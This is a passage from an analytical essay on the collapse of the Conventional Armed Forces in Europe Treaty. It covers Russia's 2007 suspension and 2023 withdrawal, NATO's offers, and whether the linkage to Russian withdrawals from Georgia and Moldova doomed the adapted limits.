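Wilcox suspects that Moscow was only "checking the box" before a suspension it had already decided on. His best evidence is that Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian arms control diplomat, later told the Joint Consultative Group that preparations had been under way since April. However, RFE/RL's *Emergency Meeting On CFE Treaty Opens In Vienna* (2007) reports that Antonov told reporters before the meeting opened that Russia had not declared a moratorium and was not talking about withdrawal. Wilcox also allows that Moscow could still have changed its mind. A government can prepare a threat and still hope not to carry it out, but the allies' draft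 gave Russia little reason not to go ahead.

Russia's position hardened at once. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, the general responsible for treaties at the Defence Ministry, said after the conference that Yeltsin had never signed any papers linking the withdrawals to the treaty. He claimed that a minor member of the delegation had signed a promise only to start negotiations about a future withdrawal. This might loosely describe the arrangement for Batumi and Akhalkalaki, but not the promise on Moldova, which had a deadline. Until then Russia had mostly argued that its promises were separate from the treaty, but Buzhinsky was now claiming that Russia had promised less.

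### The suspension

Putin signed the decree on 14 July 2007. It covered the CFE Treaty, the Budapest agreement that had divided the eastern group's weapons among its members, and the 1996 Flank Document. It would take effect 150 days after Russia notified the Netherlands. Two days after he signed it, NATO's members answered that inspections and the exchange of information went "to the core" of the treaty, and said they hoped Russia would join them in "constructive and creative dialogue".

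The 150 days came from the treaty's article on withdrawal. The treaty has no article on suspension, and NATO had warned in June that a unilateral suspension would be a direct violation. Antonov replied that if international law allows withdrawal, which is the greater step, it also allows suspension. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later cited a precedent from 1870, when Russia's foreign minister recommended rejecting the discriminatory terms that the victors of the Crimean War had imposed.

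Two legal analysts whom Wilcox cites thought the suspension violated both the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out general rules for treaties. There is also a practical objection to Antonov's reasoning, because a state that withdraws can no longer hold the others to the treaty, whereas Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group while the allies kept supplying their data and observing their limits. This may have been better for Russia's armed forces than either full membership or withdrawal.

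In November the Duma approved the suspension by 418 votes to 0 and the Federation Council by 137 to 0, leaving the president free to end it. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Kislyak told the deputies that Russia was merely "freezing" the treaty. But he also said that it would never go back to the 1990 version and would apply only the adapted one, if NATO met Russia's conditions. General Yuri Baluyevsky, the chief of the General Staff, dwelt on the flank limits, which he said Russia had been arm-twisted into accepting in 1999, when the army was "on its knees". He also objected to the 46 inspections that NATO states carried out in Russia each year.

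The suspension took effect on 12 December 2007. Russia no longer considered itself bound by any of the treaty's limits, and it stopped three activities:

- supplying detailed annual data on its forces;
- notifying the other parties of changes to those data;
- receiving and carrying out inspections.

A few days later the other parties exchanged their annual data in Vienna and gave Russia a copy, but Russia gave them no detailed figures. On 18 December the Russian delegation circulated overall totals as a gesture of "good will". The totals did not show which brigade or regiment held the weapons or where it was based, so nobody could use them to check the flanks.

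That month Russia also moved two motorised rifle brigades into the North Caucasus. A source in the Defence Ministry told the Interfax news agency that such measures exceeded the flank limits. Wilcox is more cautious, because whether Russia exceeded the limits depended on how many weapons counted under the treaty the brigades had. After the suspension, other governments could not send inspectors to check.

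### The offer of parallel actions

To save the treaty, the United States delegation presented a package of "parallel actions" in the Joint Consultative Group in September 2007. NATO's members would move to ratify the adapted treaty by the spring of 2008 while Russia fulfilled its commitments on Georgia and Moldova. Officials discussed the package at Bad Saarow in Germany, in Paris and in Madrid, and the foreign ministers discussed it in the NATO-Russia Council on 7 December, according to NATO. They did not reach agreement before the suspension took effect. Wilcox reports that the Russians noticed some short-lived flexibility in the American position on the Istanbul commitments, but the two sides still disagreed about those commitments and the flank limits.

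On 28 March 2008 the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body, published the outline of the package in NATO's *NAC Statement on CFE*. Once the two sides had agreed on the package, several things would happen at the same time:

- The allies would "move forward on ratification" in parallel with "specific, agreed steps" by Russia to resolve the outstanding issues over its forces and facilities in Moldova and Georgia.
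- NATO and Russia would urge all parties to promise politically to observe the adapted treaty's ceilings until it entered into force.
- The allies outside the treaty would repeat publicly that they were ready to apply for membership, and would be open to discussing the terms with Russia beforehand.
- NATO and Russia would agree on a definition of "substantial combat forces".

Once the adapted treaty entered into force, the allies would review it with the other parties and consider changes to the ceilings "where possible". Russia could then raise its concerns about any part of the text.

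This changed NATO's position, because the Prague formula had required Russia to move first and now the two sides would move together. The council also wrote of "resolving" issues over Russian forces, a looser word than withdrawal. The Jamestown Foundation complained that the package in essence gave up the old link between ratification and complete withdrawal, and that it left Gudauta for Russia and Georgia to sort out. The foundation opposed almost any concession to Moscow, so it may have overstated how much the allies were giving away, but its complaint is evidence that they had moved.

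The package also addressed some of the demands Russia made in June 2007. It included work on a definition of "substantial combat forces", and a promise by all parties to observe the new ceilings would have come close to the provisional application Russia wanted.

Russia nevertheless found the offer lopsided. In December 2008 Lavrov contrasted the detailed actions expected of Russia with NATO's "amorphous promises". He had a point about the main exchange. Russia would have taken specific steps on its troops and bases that it could not easily reverse. NATO's governments would have "moved forward" on ratification, but the published statement set no date for finishing it, and they could not guarantee the votes of their parliaments, least of all the US Senate.

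Lavrov's description is less fair to the rest of the package, but the rest did not include what the Russian military most wanted. The council praised the flank regime in its statement and offered Russia only a chance to raise objections later. If Russia had promised to observe all the adapted treaty's ceilings in the meantime, it would presumably have accepted the flank limits again, four months after escaping them. Wilcox says the commitments to Georgia and Moldova stopped the negotiations, but Russia's public statements suggest that the flank limits were nearly as great an obstacle. At NATO's summit in Bucharest on 4 April, Putin spoke of the limits' "colonial character" and said he had asked President Bush whether anyone could restrict the movement of American troops from California to Texas.

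In May Baluyevsky suggested a different exchange to his NATO counterparts. Russia would end its suspension if some arrangement covering all Russian territory in the treaty area replaced the flank limits. He said the government had not formally adopted the idea, and nobody in Moscow followed it up. He left his post the next month. If he spoke for anyone besides himself, the General Staff might have accepted the treaty without flank limits, whether or not the adapted version was ratified.

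That spring, allied officials agreed to hold to the March statement and "remain patient", according to *cable 08USNATO171*, an American report from NATO headquarters published by WikiLeaks. The cable also describes discussions with the Georgian authorities on the former air base at Gudauta as a prerequisite for the next American-Russian meeting, which the Americans hoped to hold in late May. The dispute over Gudauta was thus still delaying talks seven years after Russia had declared the base closed.

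The parallel-actions talks had made little progress when Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, and the negotiations stopped. Russia then recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, so Russia and NATO now disagreed about which government had the right to consent to Russian troops there.

### Thirty-six states look for a framework

In May 2009 Russia submitted a memorandum on restoring the treaty. It proposed a clearly defined package of steps to be taken over time, so that nobody could interpret the terms differently later. This seems to have been a reply to NATO's vagueness the year before. But the steps were the conditions Russia had been setting since 2006. Abolishing the flank limits was now "an absolutely necessary precondition", and Russia offered nothing new on Georgia and Moldova. By December Lavrov was calling the past two years "effectively lost".

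President Obama, who took office in 2009, wanted better relations with Russia, and in June 2010 the allies proposed a fresh start. The talks included the thirty treaty parties and the six NATO members outside the treaty: Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia. This partly met Russia's old complaint about the Baltic states, which would now take part from the beginning. The 36 states sought only to agree a short framework document with the principles for opening negotiations on a modernised system in 2011, not to revise the adapted treaty.

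The talks took about fifteen rounds, mostly in Vienna, some between two governments and some among all of them. At the OSCE summit in Astana in December 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev said he hoped the deadlock might be broken. A former senior American official told Wilcox that in the end everyone except Russia agreed on a text.

In the Arms Control Association's *Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, published in March 2012, the German arms control researcher Wolfgang Zellner attributes the breakdown to a dispute over how to word the principle that foreign forces need the host state's consent. Russia accepted the principle but not the phrase "in its internationally recognized borders", which the United States and other NATO countries wanted to add. Almost every government regarded Abkhazia and South Ossetia as parts of Georgia, so the phrase would have meant that Russia's new bases there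 lacked the consent of their lawful host. Without it, Russia could sign and point to the consent of the two governments it had recognised. In October 2010 Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said that the bases should not even be a topic of the talks, because those two states had agreed to them.

The phrase mattered to Georgia for the same reason. If Georgia had signed a general rule on consent that did not mention its borders, Russia could later have used the rule to defend its bases. Neither side could therefore give way on the wording, even in a preliminary document, without appearing to concede the dispute over Georgia's territory.

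The second obstacle was transparency. NATO's members wanted Russia to resume some exchange of information during the negotiations. Ulyanov later said that this would have meant handing over data, and probably admitting inspectors, which would have contradicted the 2007 suspension. He named this and the wording on borders as the two preconditions that had made agreement impossible. Zellner identifies the same two obstacles.

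Accounts differ on who was to blame. Ulyanov complained of a "notorious" chief American negotiator. Wilcox's American source doubted that Antonov's delegation was serious, since it kept bringing up missile defence and NATO's enlargement as debating points and seemed to enjoy seeing how much it could extract. He also said that Russia wanted a say over the presence of its own forces in Georgia and Moldova, and avoided discussing it. Ulyanov and the American source were each defending their own side. Graef attributes the failure simply to the unresolved conflicts in the two countries.

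The 36 states broke off in May 2011 without arranging another meeting.

Zellner thought the states could get round the problem by limiting and inspecting the forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia without deciding whose territory the regions were. Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization had just required a "status-neutral" arrangement of this kind for the border crossings between Russia and the two regions, and Georgia, a member, had accepted it. But Zellner expected the US Senate to refuse to ratify any arms treaty built this way, so he suggested a political agreement instead.

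That would have meant relying on the type of promise that had caused the trouble in 1999. Zellner answered this doubt by pointing to the Vienna Document, a political agreement under which OSCE states notify one another of exercises and admit inspectors, and which had generally worked. But his article also reports that Russia refused two visits under the document in early 2012, citing force majeure, because its government had not yet decided to pay for them.

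### NATO stops carrying out the treaty towards Russia

The parties held their five-yearly review conference on 29 September 2011 but could not agree on a final document. Moldova, which chaired the conference, issued a summary that mentioned the suspension and the presence of forces without the host's free consent. Russia dismissed the summary as the chairman's personal opinion.

In November the United States and its allies stopped carrying out their treaty obligations towards Russia but kept fulfilling them towards all the other parties. In practice, this meant they no longer gave Russia their annual data. They had kept supplying the data for four years after Russia stopped supplying its own, hoping to persuade Russia to return to compliance.

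Their decision had little effect on Moscow. The Foreign Ministry said that Russia had never claimed a right to the data after 2007, and that the Vienna Document and another OSCE exchange gave it enough information. Those arrangements are less detailed than the CFE Treaty's, but Russia evidently did not mind. It responded by ceasing to circulate its annual one-page summary of its weapons. Russia now took part in the treaty only through the Joint Consultative Group.

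Officials in Washington were losing interest as well. In January 2012 Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior official for arms control, said in an interview that the CFE Treaty "simply is not relevant anymore" to Europe's security. Russia began to argue for a new agreement that would include drones, carrier-based aircraft and naval forces, areas in which NATO was stronger. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, there was no prospect of reviving the treaty or agreeing on a new one.

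### Withdrawal

Russia left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015. Its delegate, Anton Mazur, said that meetings had been reduced to reading out the agenda and adjourning, and that attending them made no political, practical or financial sense. Ulyanov added that American cables published by WikiLeaks showed Washington pressing its allies not to discuss substantive matters there. He denied that the decision was connected with Ukraine. Belarus agreed to look after Russia's interests in the group, and Antonov, by then a deputy defence minister, insisted that "in legal terms we remain in the treaty".

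Russia stayed in the treaty on those terms for eight more years. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, other parties began to suspend the treaty towards individual states. Ukraine effectively stopped applying it that month. According to Belarusian lawmakers, the Czech Republic notified Belarus in August 2022 that it was suspending its obligations. Poland suspended its obligations towards Belarus in March 2023 because Belarus supported the invasion, and Belarus suspended the treaty towards both countries that October.

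On 10 May 2023 Putin asked parliament to approve a withdrawal. The Duma voted for it unanimously six days later, and on 9 June Russia gave the other parties the required 150 days' notice. It stated three reasons, which Graef sets out:

- Several states had joined NATO without any corresponding change in the treaty's membership or its two groups.
- NATO's members had not ratified the Agreement on Adaptation.
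- They had taken other actions contrary to the treaty's aims, particularly by transferring conventional weapons, presumably to Ukraine.

The first two were grievances from June 2007. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, who handled the matter in parliament, gave more weight to recent events, telling the press that Finland's accession to NATO, Sweden's decision to follow and the prospect of American troops on Finnish soil had made it impossible to stay in the treaty. The withdrawal changed little in practice, since Russia had not applied the treaty for almost sixteen years.

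Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023. On the same day the North Atlantic Council announced that all the allies that were parties to the treaty would suspend it "for as long as necessary". Poland did so immediately and did not rule out withdrawing. The United States suspended it after 30 days. Germany waited 150 days, the notice period for a withdrawal, so its suspension began only in April 2024. Turkey stressed that Europe still needed the treaty's basic principles.

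By the end of 2023, 19 of the 29 remaining parties had formally notified the Netherlands that they were suspending the treaty. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Moldova had announced neither a suspension nor a withdrawal, and Belarus had suspended the treaty only towards the two countries with which it was in dispute. Some allies said they would continue to apply parts of the treaty among themselves and carry out inspections outside it to maintain their inspectors' skills.

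## Did the linkage doom the renegotiated limits?

NATO's condition was enough on its own to keep the Adapted CFE Treaty from entering into force. The evidence that it also drove Russia out of the CFE Treaty is weaker. Critics of the policy tend to argue that the allies refused to ratify, Russia lost patience and the limits collapsed as a result. The events did happen in that order, but the condition caused the collapse only if Russia would have stayed once the allies had ratified, and it deprived Europe of the new limits only if the other signatories would have let them take effect.

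### Who else could block the treaty?

If all 22 NATO members among the signatories had ratified the treaty by the end of 2004, 25 of the 30 signatories would have done so, counting Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia. Ukraine had approved it and only had to deposit its ratification papers with the Netherlands. The treaty would still have needed ratification by Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova, and any one of them could have delayed its entry into force.

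Georgia would probably have refused to ratify the adapted treaty even without NATO's linkage. It had warned of this at the 2001 review conference, and Russia did not agree to leave Batumi and Akhalkalaki until May 2005. Georgian deputies would have been voting for a rule that foreign forces need the host country's consent while two Russian bases remained in Georgia against the government's wishes.

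Moldova is harder to judge. Its delegation took a similar line in 2001, but its government was then friendly to Moscow, and Dunay mentions signs that it might let Russia keep a base legally, although the constitution forbids foreign troops. A government willing to do that could presumably have ratified the treaty too. Ratification became very unlikely when President Voronin refused to sign the Kozak plan in November 2003.

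Azerbaijan had its own grievance over the Armenian-held weapons in Nagorno-Karabakh. NATO's condition did not cover them, but the treaty needed Azerbaijan's ratification as much as any other state's. There is no evidence that Azerbaijan would have refused if every other state had ratified. But Kühn notes that officials in both Armenia and Azerbaijan talked of leaving the CFE Treaty shortly after Russia suspended it, so neither country seems to have been strongly committed to it.

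Georgia may have held out partly because the alliance supported it. It was a small country that depended on Russian gas, and it might have given way if 28 or 29 other states had ratified and were waiting for it. Dropping NATO's condition might therefore have weakened Georgia's veto too, which is the outcome Dunay feared.

### Whom would the limits have constrained?

A ceiling matters most to a state that wants more weapons than the ceiling allows, and after 1999 few European governments wanted more. The Arms Control Association's *Endgame* lists the 19 NATO members' holdings at the time of the Istanbul summit and the national ceilings they proposed for themselves. The association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* compares total holdings in January 2007, the last year in which Russia supplied full data, with the limits that applied then.

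| Forces | Date | Held | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's 19 members, tanks | 1999 | 16,540 | 19,096 | 87% |
| NATO's 19 members, armoured combat vehicles | 1999 | 25,185 | 31,787 | 79% |
| NATO's 19 members, combat aircraft | 1999 | 4,587 | 7,273 | 63% |
| NATO's 22 treaty parties, all five kinds | January 2007 | 61,281 | 101,697 | 60% |
| Russia, all five kinds | January 2007 | 23,266 | 28,216 | 82% |
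| Russia on the flanks, tanks | End of 2001 | 1,294 | 1,300 | Over 99% |
| Russia on the flanks, armoured combat vehicles | End of 2001 | 2,044 | 2,140 | 96% |
| Russia on the flanks, artillery | End of 2001 | 1,557 | 1,680 | 93% |

NATO's members were far below their ceilings, and the gap was growing. Even after enlargement, the alliance in 2007 held about 17,500 fewer weapons than the 78,800 the 1990 treaty had allowed its original sixteen members.

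In June 2007 Russia complained that enlargement had taken NATO over the treaty's group limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this argument false because the limits applied to a group of states defined in 1990, not to NATO, and Poland and the other newcomers remained in the eastern group. This is correct in law, but it doesn't address Russia's concern that the alliance's members could now hold almost 102,000 weapons between them. The better answer is that the members did not want to hold that many.

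American forces were also far below their limit. The adapted treaty would have allowed the United States 1,812 tanks in Europe. It declared nine in 2014 and 61 a year later, when it sent more to reinforce NATO operations after Russia seized Crimea, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *CFE 2015* (2015). Although no new ceiling required it, Britain cut its attack helicopters by 48% and its combat aircraft by 46% between 2007 and 2017, according to the ministry's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings* (2017).

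The flank limit on Russia was the exception. By its own count, Russia was only six tanks below it at the end of 2001. Russia's generals resented this limit most, and the adapted treaty would have made it binding. If NATO had ratified the treaty, Moscow would therefore have received both the new structure it had asked for in 1997 and the restriction it most wanted to escape. Russia accepted that trade when it ratified in 2004 but no longer did by 2007, and a good explanation of the collapse has to account for the change.

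### What changed in Moscow

Wilcox explains Russia's change of position by comparing its decisions to sign the adapted treaty in 1999, ratify it in 2004 and suspend the old one in 2007. For each decision, he weighs what Russia could gain from the treaty, a smaller military threat and some influence over Europe's security arrangements, against the limits on its own forces, the foreign inspections and the expense.

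| | 1999 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's decision | Sign the adapted treaty | Ratify it | Suspend the 1990 treaty |
| NATO | First eastern enlargement; air war against Yugoslavia | Second enlargement, including the Baltic states | Possible membership for Georgia and Ukraine |
| Russia's neighbours | Istanbul commitments; war in Chechnya | Some withdrawals; pressure to complete them | Rising tension with Georgia |
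| Russia at home | Weak government and economy | Stronger government, economic difficulties | Oil income; foreign debt paid off |
| Russian armed forces | Short of money and struggling in Chechnya | Some reform | New investment and a more assertive leadership |

In 1999 the treaty was valuable to Russia, which could not afford an arms race and hoped the new ceilings would soften the effects of NATO's enlargement. By 2007 the alliance had enlarged again and the new ceilings were still not in force, so Russia had received little of what it had hoped for. The treaty's restrictions had also become harder to accept, because Russia now had the money to rebuild its army and more reason to use it.

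Russian officers also thought the inspections were unfair. NATO members did not inspect one another, and they coordinated their visits to Russia, so they covered more sites without duplication. The retired General Yevgeny Buzhinsky called this "collective verification" in 2013. Russia had no comparable arrangement with its own allies. Some Russian analysts added that Russia revealed more than it learned from the exchange because Western armies were already open.

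Wilcox concludes that the costs came to outweigh the benefits, and that Russia's wish to dominate its neighbours, increasingly by military means, finally led it to abandon the treaty. He treats NATO's refusal to ratify as one of several reasons why the benefits never arrived, but he does not say how much each reason mattered, and his scheme cannot measure it. He also infers some of Moscow's thinking, writing that the Russians "must have concluded" by 2006 that the treaty was an ineffective tool in either form, without citing a document in which they said so.

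His own evidence suggests that they were slow to reach that conclusion. Russia spent six years getting relief from the old flank limits and three more negotiating the adapted treaty, then ratified it in 2004, when no NATO member had. A government that cared so little about the treaty would hardly have gone to this trouble, so earlier action by the allies could plausibly have kept Russia in for longer.

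### The other suspects

Russian officials have most often given NATO's enlargement as the explanation, but enlargement alone fits the dates badly. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the alliance in the spring of 2004, and Russia ratified the adapted treaty that December. Enlargement at first made Moscow want the new limits more, because they offered the only way to bring the three countries under a ceiling. Dunay similarly writes that the first enlargement made adapting the treaty indispensable and the second made the adapted version's entry into force vital.

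Enlargement therefore hurt the treaty mainly in combination with NATO's condition. The alliance admitted the three states but, by withholding ratification, kept them out of the treaty they would have joined. Russia complained of what SIPRI called "a legal black hole" along its borders. SIPRI also records that NATO pledged, the year they joined, not to deploy substantial numbers of treaty-limited weapons in its new member states. The alliance kept far fewer tanks in the region than it could have, but a political pledge was a poor substitute for a treaty ceiling, and NATO's members were making the same argument to Russia about Moldova.

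American plans in 2006 and 2007 to use bases in Bulgaria and Romania and to put missile defences in central Europe fit the timing of the suspension better. Yet the adapted treaty would have helped Russia with the bases, since any American tanks there would have counted towards the host's territorial ceiling. Missile interceptors are not among the five kinds of weapon that the treaty counts, so no version of it could have limited them, and they were not among the six grievances Russia submitted in May 2007. The missile plans surely worsened relations, and Russian negotiators raised them again in 2010 and 2011, but it is difficult to see how they made suspending this particular treaty useful.

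The war in Chechnya explains the first delay. SIPRI dates Russia's formal breach of the 1996 flank rules to 31 May 1999, before the adapted treaty existed. The Chechen wars also led Russia's commanders to see the flank limits as a nuisance, and they kept that view after the fighting ended.

The war in Georgia came eight months after the suspension, so it can explain the suspension only if Moscow was already preparing for war. The Russian military analyst Pavel Felgengauer, whom Wilcox quotes, thought something close to this. He wrote in 2015 that the top brass was preparing to use force to confirm Russia's dominance in the region and that the treaty "was definitely in the way". Russia moved brigades into the North Caucasus in December 2007, which supports his view. But it had handed over its base at Batumi only a month earlier, ahead of schedule, which would be odd if it expected to fight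 in Georgia. Wilcox leaves the question open, and the evidence available outside the Russian archives does not settle it.

Graef offers the broadest explanation. In his view, the arms control agreements of the 1990s confirmed the military situation of the time and allowed gradual change towards a European order that every state, including Russia, could accept. The agreements lost much of their value when the two sides could not agree on Russia's status and role in Europe. Political differences prevented reform, which made the agreements even less relevant.

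In 2008 President Medvedev called the ratification crisis a sign of flaws in Europe's security arrangements and proposed replacing them with a new, legally binding treaty, but the idea found little support in the West. The talks of 2010 and 2011 broke down partly over whether Abkhazia and South Ossetia belonged to Georgia, a dispute that no compromise about ratification dates could have settled.

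Graef's explanation is less convincing as an account of how the trouble began. In 1999, a few months after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Russian objections, the two sides also disagreed about Russia's role in Europe, and they still signed. That disagreement was present throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why the treaty survived in 1999 and failed in 2007. Nor is it really separate from the linkage, because the dispute over the Istanbul commitments was about whether Russia may keep troops in a neighbouring country that wants them gone, which is a large part of what its role in Europe means.

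### If NATO had ratified between 2002 and 2004

By early 2002 Russia said it was within the new flank limits, the condition NATO had set in December 1999. Some allies wanted to ratify on that basis. In May 2004 Eurasia Daily Monitor, which opposed ratifying then, reported that certain West European governments were moving to "initiate ratification procedures", while the Baltic states warned against doing so too early. In December 2002 the Duma had singled out the United States and Turkey as the allies responsible for the delay in ratification.

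The US Senate would have been the hardest parliament to win over. Neither President Clinton nor President Bush submitted the treaty, so nobody knows how the Senate would have voted. A third of the senators plus one could have blocked the treaty. Kühn thinks submitting it in 2000, after Jesse Helms's threats, would have been a "forlorn hope". The odds were probably somewhat better later, because Helms left the Senate in January 2003 and Congress was busy with other matters. But the fourteen conditions of 1997 remained in force, and Democrats had shared the Republicans' suspicion of Russia.

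The Senate had attached conditions when it approved the Flank Document, and in 2003 it might well have done the same with the adapted treaty, this time requiring the president to deposit the ratification only when Russian troops had left Georgia and Moldova. The linkage would then have survived as American law, with the European allies opposed to it.

If the Senate had nevertheless agreed without such a term, Georgia would still have had two Russian bases that Moscow refused to close. The main advantage would have been that Georgia's ratification was the last one needed. Russia would then have had a direct reason to settle the matter with Tbilisi, since that was the only remaining obstacle to limits on the Baltic states. But the French and German governments might instead have urged Georgia to compromise, and Russia's pressure on Georgia in 2001 gives little reason to think it would have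 waited patiently.

Ratification would have taken time even if every state had been willing. The 1990 treaty took two years from signature to entry into force. If the allies had started ratifying after the Prague summit, the new limits could hardly have applied before the end of 2004. If Georgia had waited until Russia left its bases, the limits would not have applied before late 2007.

Early ratification would still have changed the argument of 2007, because Putin's demand that every NATO country ratify would already have been met. He could have found other grounds, since the General Staff wanted to be rid of the flank limits anyway. But Russia would have had to denounce a treaty that its own parliament had just approved and the allies had approved too, which would have been harder to explain to the French and the Germans. Inspections would probably have continued past December 2007.

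### If NATO had ratified after the March 2006 agreements

At its Riga summit in November 2006, NATO could have accepted Russia's proposal to bring the treaty into force in 2007 and left Gudauta and Transnistria to separate talks. That decision would have been easier to defend at that point because Russia had signed a timetable for leaving Batumi and Akhalkalaki.

If one country had blocked the treaty in 2007, it would probably have been Moldova. The Russian withdrawal there had stopped, and ratifying would have meant giving up one of Moldova's few means of pressure on Russia. Georgia had more to gain and might have agreed to ratify once Russian forces were leaving Akhalkalaki. Its foreign ministry was still complaining about Gudauta in November 2007, but Georgia also wanted to join NATO, so the allies had some influence over it.

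The Senate would have been harder to persuade than in 2003. By then, according to Kühn, Congress was repeating its 1990s language on Georgia and Moldova almost word for word. Senators would also have had to accept that Russia could keep troops in both countries, even though it had promised in 1999 to leave Moldova altogether.

Time was also short. Thirteen months passed between the Sochi agreements and Putin's April 2007 speech, and the Senate had needed a year to deal with the much simpler Flank Document. The allies could have started ratifying in that time but not finished. By the spring of 2007 Russia already wanted more than ratification, though a few ratifications under way in Western Europe might have softened its demands. NATO later tried something similar with its package of parallel actions, and Russia turned it down. By then the suspension had taken effect and Russia's armed forces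 were benefiting from it, so the refusal is only partial evidence of what Moscow would have done two years earlier.

If everything had gone well, the new limits would have entered into force in the spring or summer of 2008, shortly before Russia and Georgia went to war that August.

### If NATO had never set the condition

If NATO had said in 1999 that it would ratify as soon as Russia was within the treaty's limits, and had kept to that, little would have changed for the first two years, because Russia was over its flank limits until 2002. The European allies would then have ratified one by one, perhaps fifteen or twenty of them by 2004.

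Without a common NATO position, the United States would still have had its own condition. Helms made his threat in February 1999, nine months before the summit and almost two years before the alliance tied ratification to the withdrawals. Only Georgia, Moldova and perhaps Turkey would have held out with Washington. That would have embarrassed the Americans and might eventually have led them to give way. It would also have left Georgia and Moldova with one powerful supporter instead of twenty.

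The condition is also hard to separate from the promises. Wilcox thinks the adapted treaty would probably not have been signed without the Istanbul commitments, since every state had to agree and Moldova and Georgia would have refused. NATO could have accepted Russia's promises in exchange for signing and then treated them as a separate matter, but Georgia and Moldova could not. Their parliaments would have applied the condition even if nobody else had, and the treaty could not have entered into force without them.

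This third course would probably have produced a treaty that most of Europe had ratified but that was still not in force in 2007. Russia would have had a much weaker complaint about NATO and a stronger one about Georgia. It is doubtful that this would have been better for Georgia.

### Would the limits have survived 2008, 2014 and 2022?

If the adapted treaty had been in force in August 2008, Russia would have broken the treaty's rule on host-state consent by keeping forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, just as it broke the older, shorter version of that rule. The parties would then have argued over whether to count the weapons there as being in Georgia.

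That quarrel need not have ended the treaty. Even after the war, Russia signed the New START treaty on nuclear weapons with the United States in 2010 and continued to admit inspectors under the Vienna Document, in which Georgia also took part. The parties could perhaps have tolerated a gap in the treaty's application in the southern Caucasus, as they had in Chechnya. By 2008, though, Russia would have had to accept inspections next to a war zone and a flank limit that it was determined to exceed, so suspension within a year or two seems at least as likely.

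It is much harder to imagine the limits surviving beyond 2014. Russia seized Crimea, putting forces on another party's territory against that party's will, and then strengthened its army near Ukraine. Wilcox lists two large armies that the Defence Ministry announced for western Russia in 2015 and a planned base for more than 1,300 armoured vehicles. These might have fitted under Russia's national ceiling, since it was almost 5,000 weapons below its limits in 2007. Openness would have been the greater problem, because Russia would have had to declare its new types of tank and let NATO officers visit the bases from which, according to credible reports, it was supporting the fighting in Donbas. A senior Russian diplomat said that year that Russia would be ready to talk about limits only once it had modernised and could do so "from a position of strength".

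Nothing suggests that the adapted treaty could have outlived the invasion of 2022. Russia and the United States had both ratified New START, yet Graef records that Russia suspended it in February 2023. Russia also stopped supplying annual data and suspended inspections under the Vienna Document. These agreements are the closest comparison for the adapted treaty, and they failed even though neither was tied to the Istanbul commitments.

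The linkage therefore explains much better why the new limits never took effect than why there are no limits today. It probably hastened Russia's suspension by at least some months and at most about seven years, assuming Russia would have left anyway after the annexation of Crimea at the latest.

### What the condition gained and what it cost

Georgia gained the most. Russia cut its weapons there on time and gave up Vaziani, Batumi and Akhalkalaki. NATO's condition deserves little credit for the weapons cuts, since the alliance spelled it out only two weeks before the deadline. It may have helped persuade Russia to leave Batumi and Akhalkalaki, but events in Georgia also pushed Russia to leave, and no Russian source that Wilcox or Dunay cites attributes the decision to NATO.

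Russia's withdrawal lasted, whatever caused it. When the war began in August 2008, Russia no longer had garrisons near Tbilisi, on the Turkish border or in Georgia's main Black Sea port region, and it did not return to those bases afterwards.

The linkage has a poorer record in Moldova. Russia disposed of its heavy weapons there after NATO had set its condition, but only once the OSCE had settled who would pay. It removed no ammunition after March 2004, so NATO's refusal produced no visible result there in the last three years before the suspension. The condition also required Russia to return to the flank limits. That part worked rather well, as Russia complied within about two years.

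Any loss to NATO from the linkage was mainly of information. The treaty's parties had made some 6,000 inspections by the end of 2008, according to the Arms Control Association, and NATO members made 46 a year in Russia in its last years under the treaty. From December 2007 they made none there, and the British government's annual statistics on forces in Europe had no figures for Russia. If the linkage brought the suspension forward by between eight months and seven years, then at the old rate NATO lost between about thirty and a little over three hundred inspections. It lost none if Russia would have suspended the treaty in 2007 regardless, which cannot be ruled out.

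Russia also lost access to Western bases and, from 2011, to the allies' data. But it could get much of this information from other sources, and the limits on NATO's forces stayed in place until 2023, so Russia lost less than the allies did.

The loss of the treaty's monitoring also hurt Georgia. If the treaty had still been operating, other governments could have asked in the spring of 2008 to inspect the brigades that Russia had just moved into the North Caucasus. Felgengauer thought this kind of monitoring was the treaty's real value, and it ended less than nine months before Russian troops entered Georgia. Inspectors could not have stopped the war, and Russia had kept them out of Chechnya before. But Georgia's allies would have had an official way to ask what the troops were doing in the North Caucasus, and Russia would have had to answer or refuse.

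## When does tying a treaty to another dispute work?

NATO's refusal to ratify the Adapted CFE Treaty gained little in Moldova and may have led to the loss of allied inspections in Russia. Linkage, making progress on one agreement depend on conduct in another matter, has worked better in some other cases. West Germany used it to secure access to West Berlin in 1972, and Russia used it to hold Ukraine to its promise to give up nuclear weapons. But in 1980 the United States shelved an arms treaty over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and got nothing from Moscow in return.

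### Trades and threats

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) distinguished two reasons for linking issues. They observed that in most of the well-known cases, a country tried to use its dominant position or veto on one issue to get its way on another. But governments can also link issues because both sides gain, as in ordinary trade.

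Suppose country A wants to fish in country B's waters, which would benefit A by 5 and harm B by 3. Country B wants A to release more water from a dam, which would benefit B by 5 and harm A by 3. Each would refuse the other's request on its own, but if they agree to both, each gains 2.

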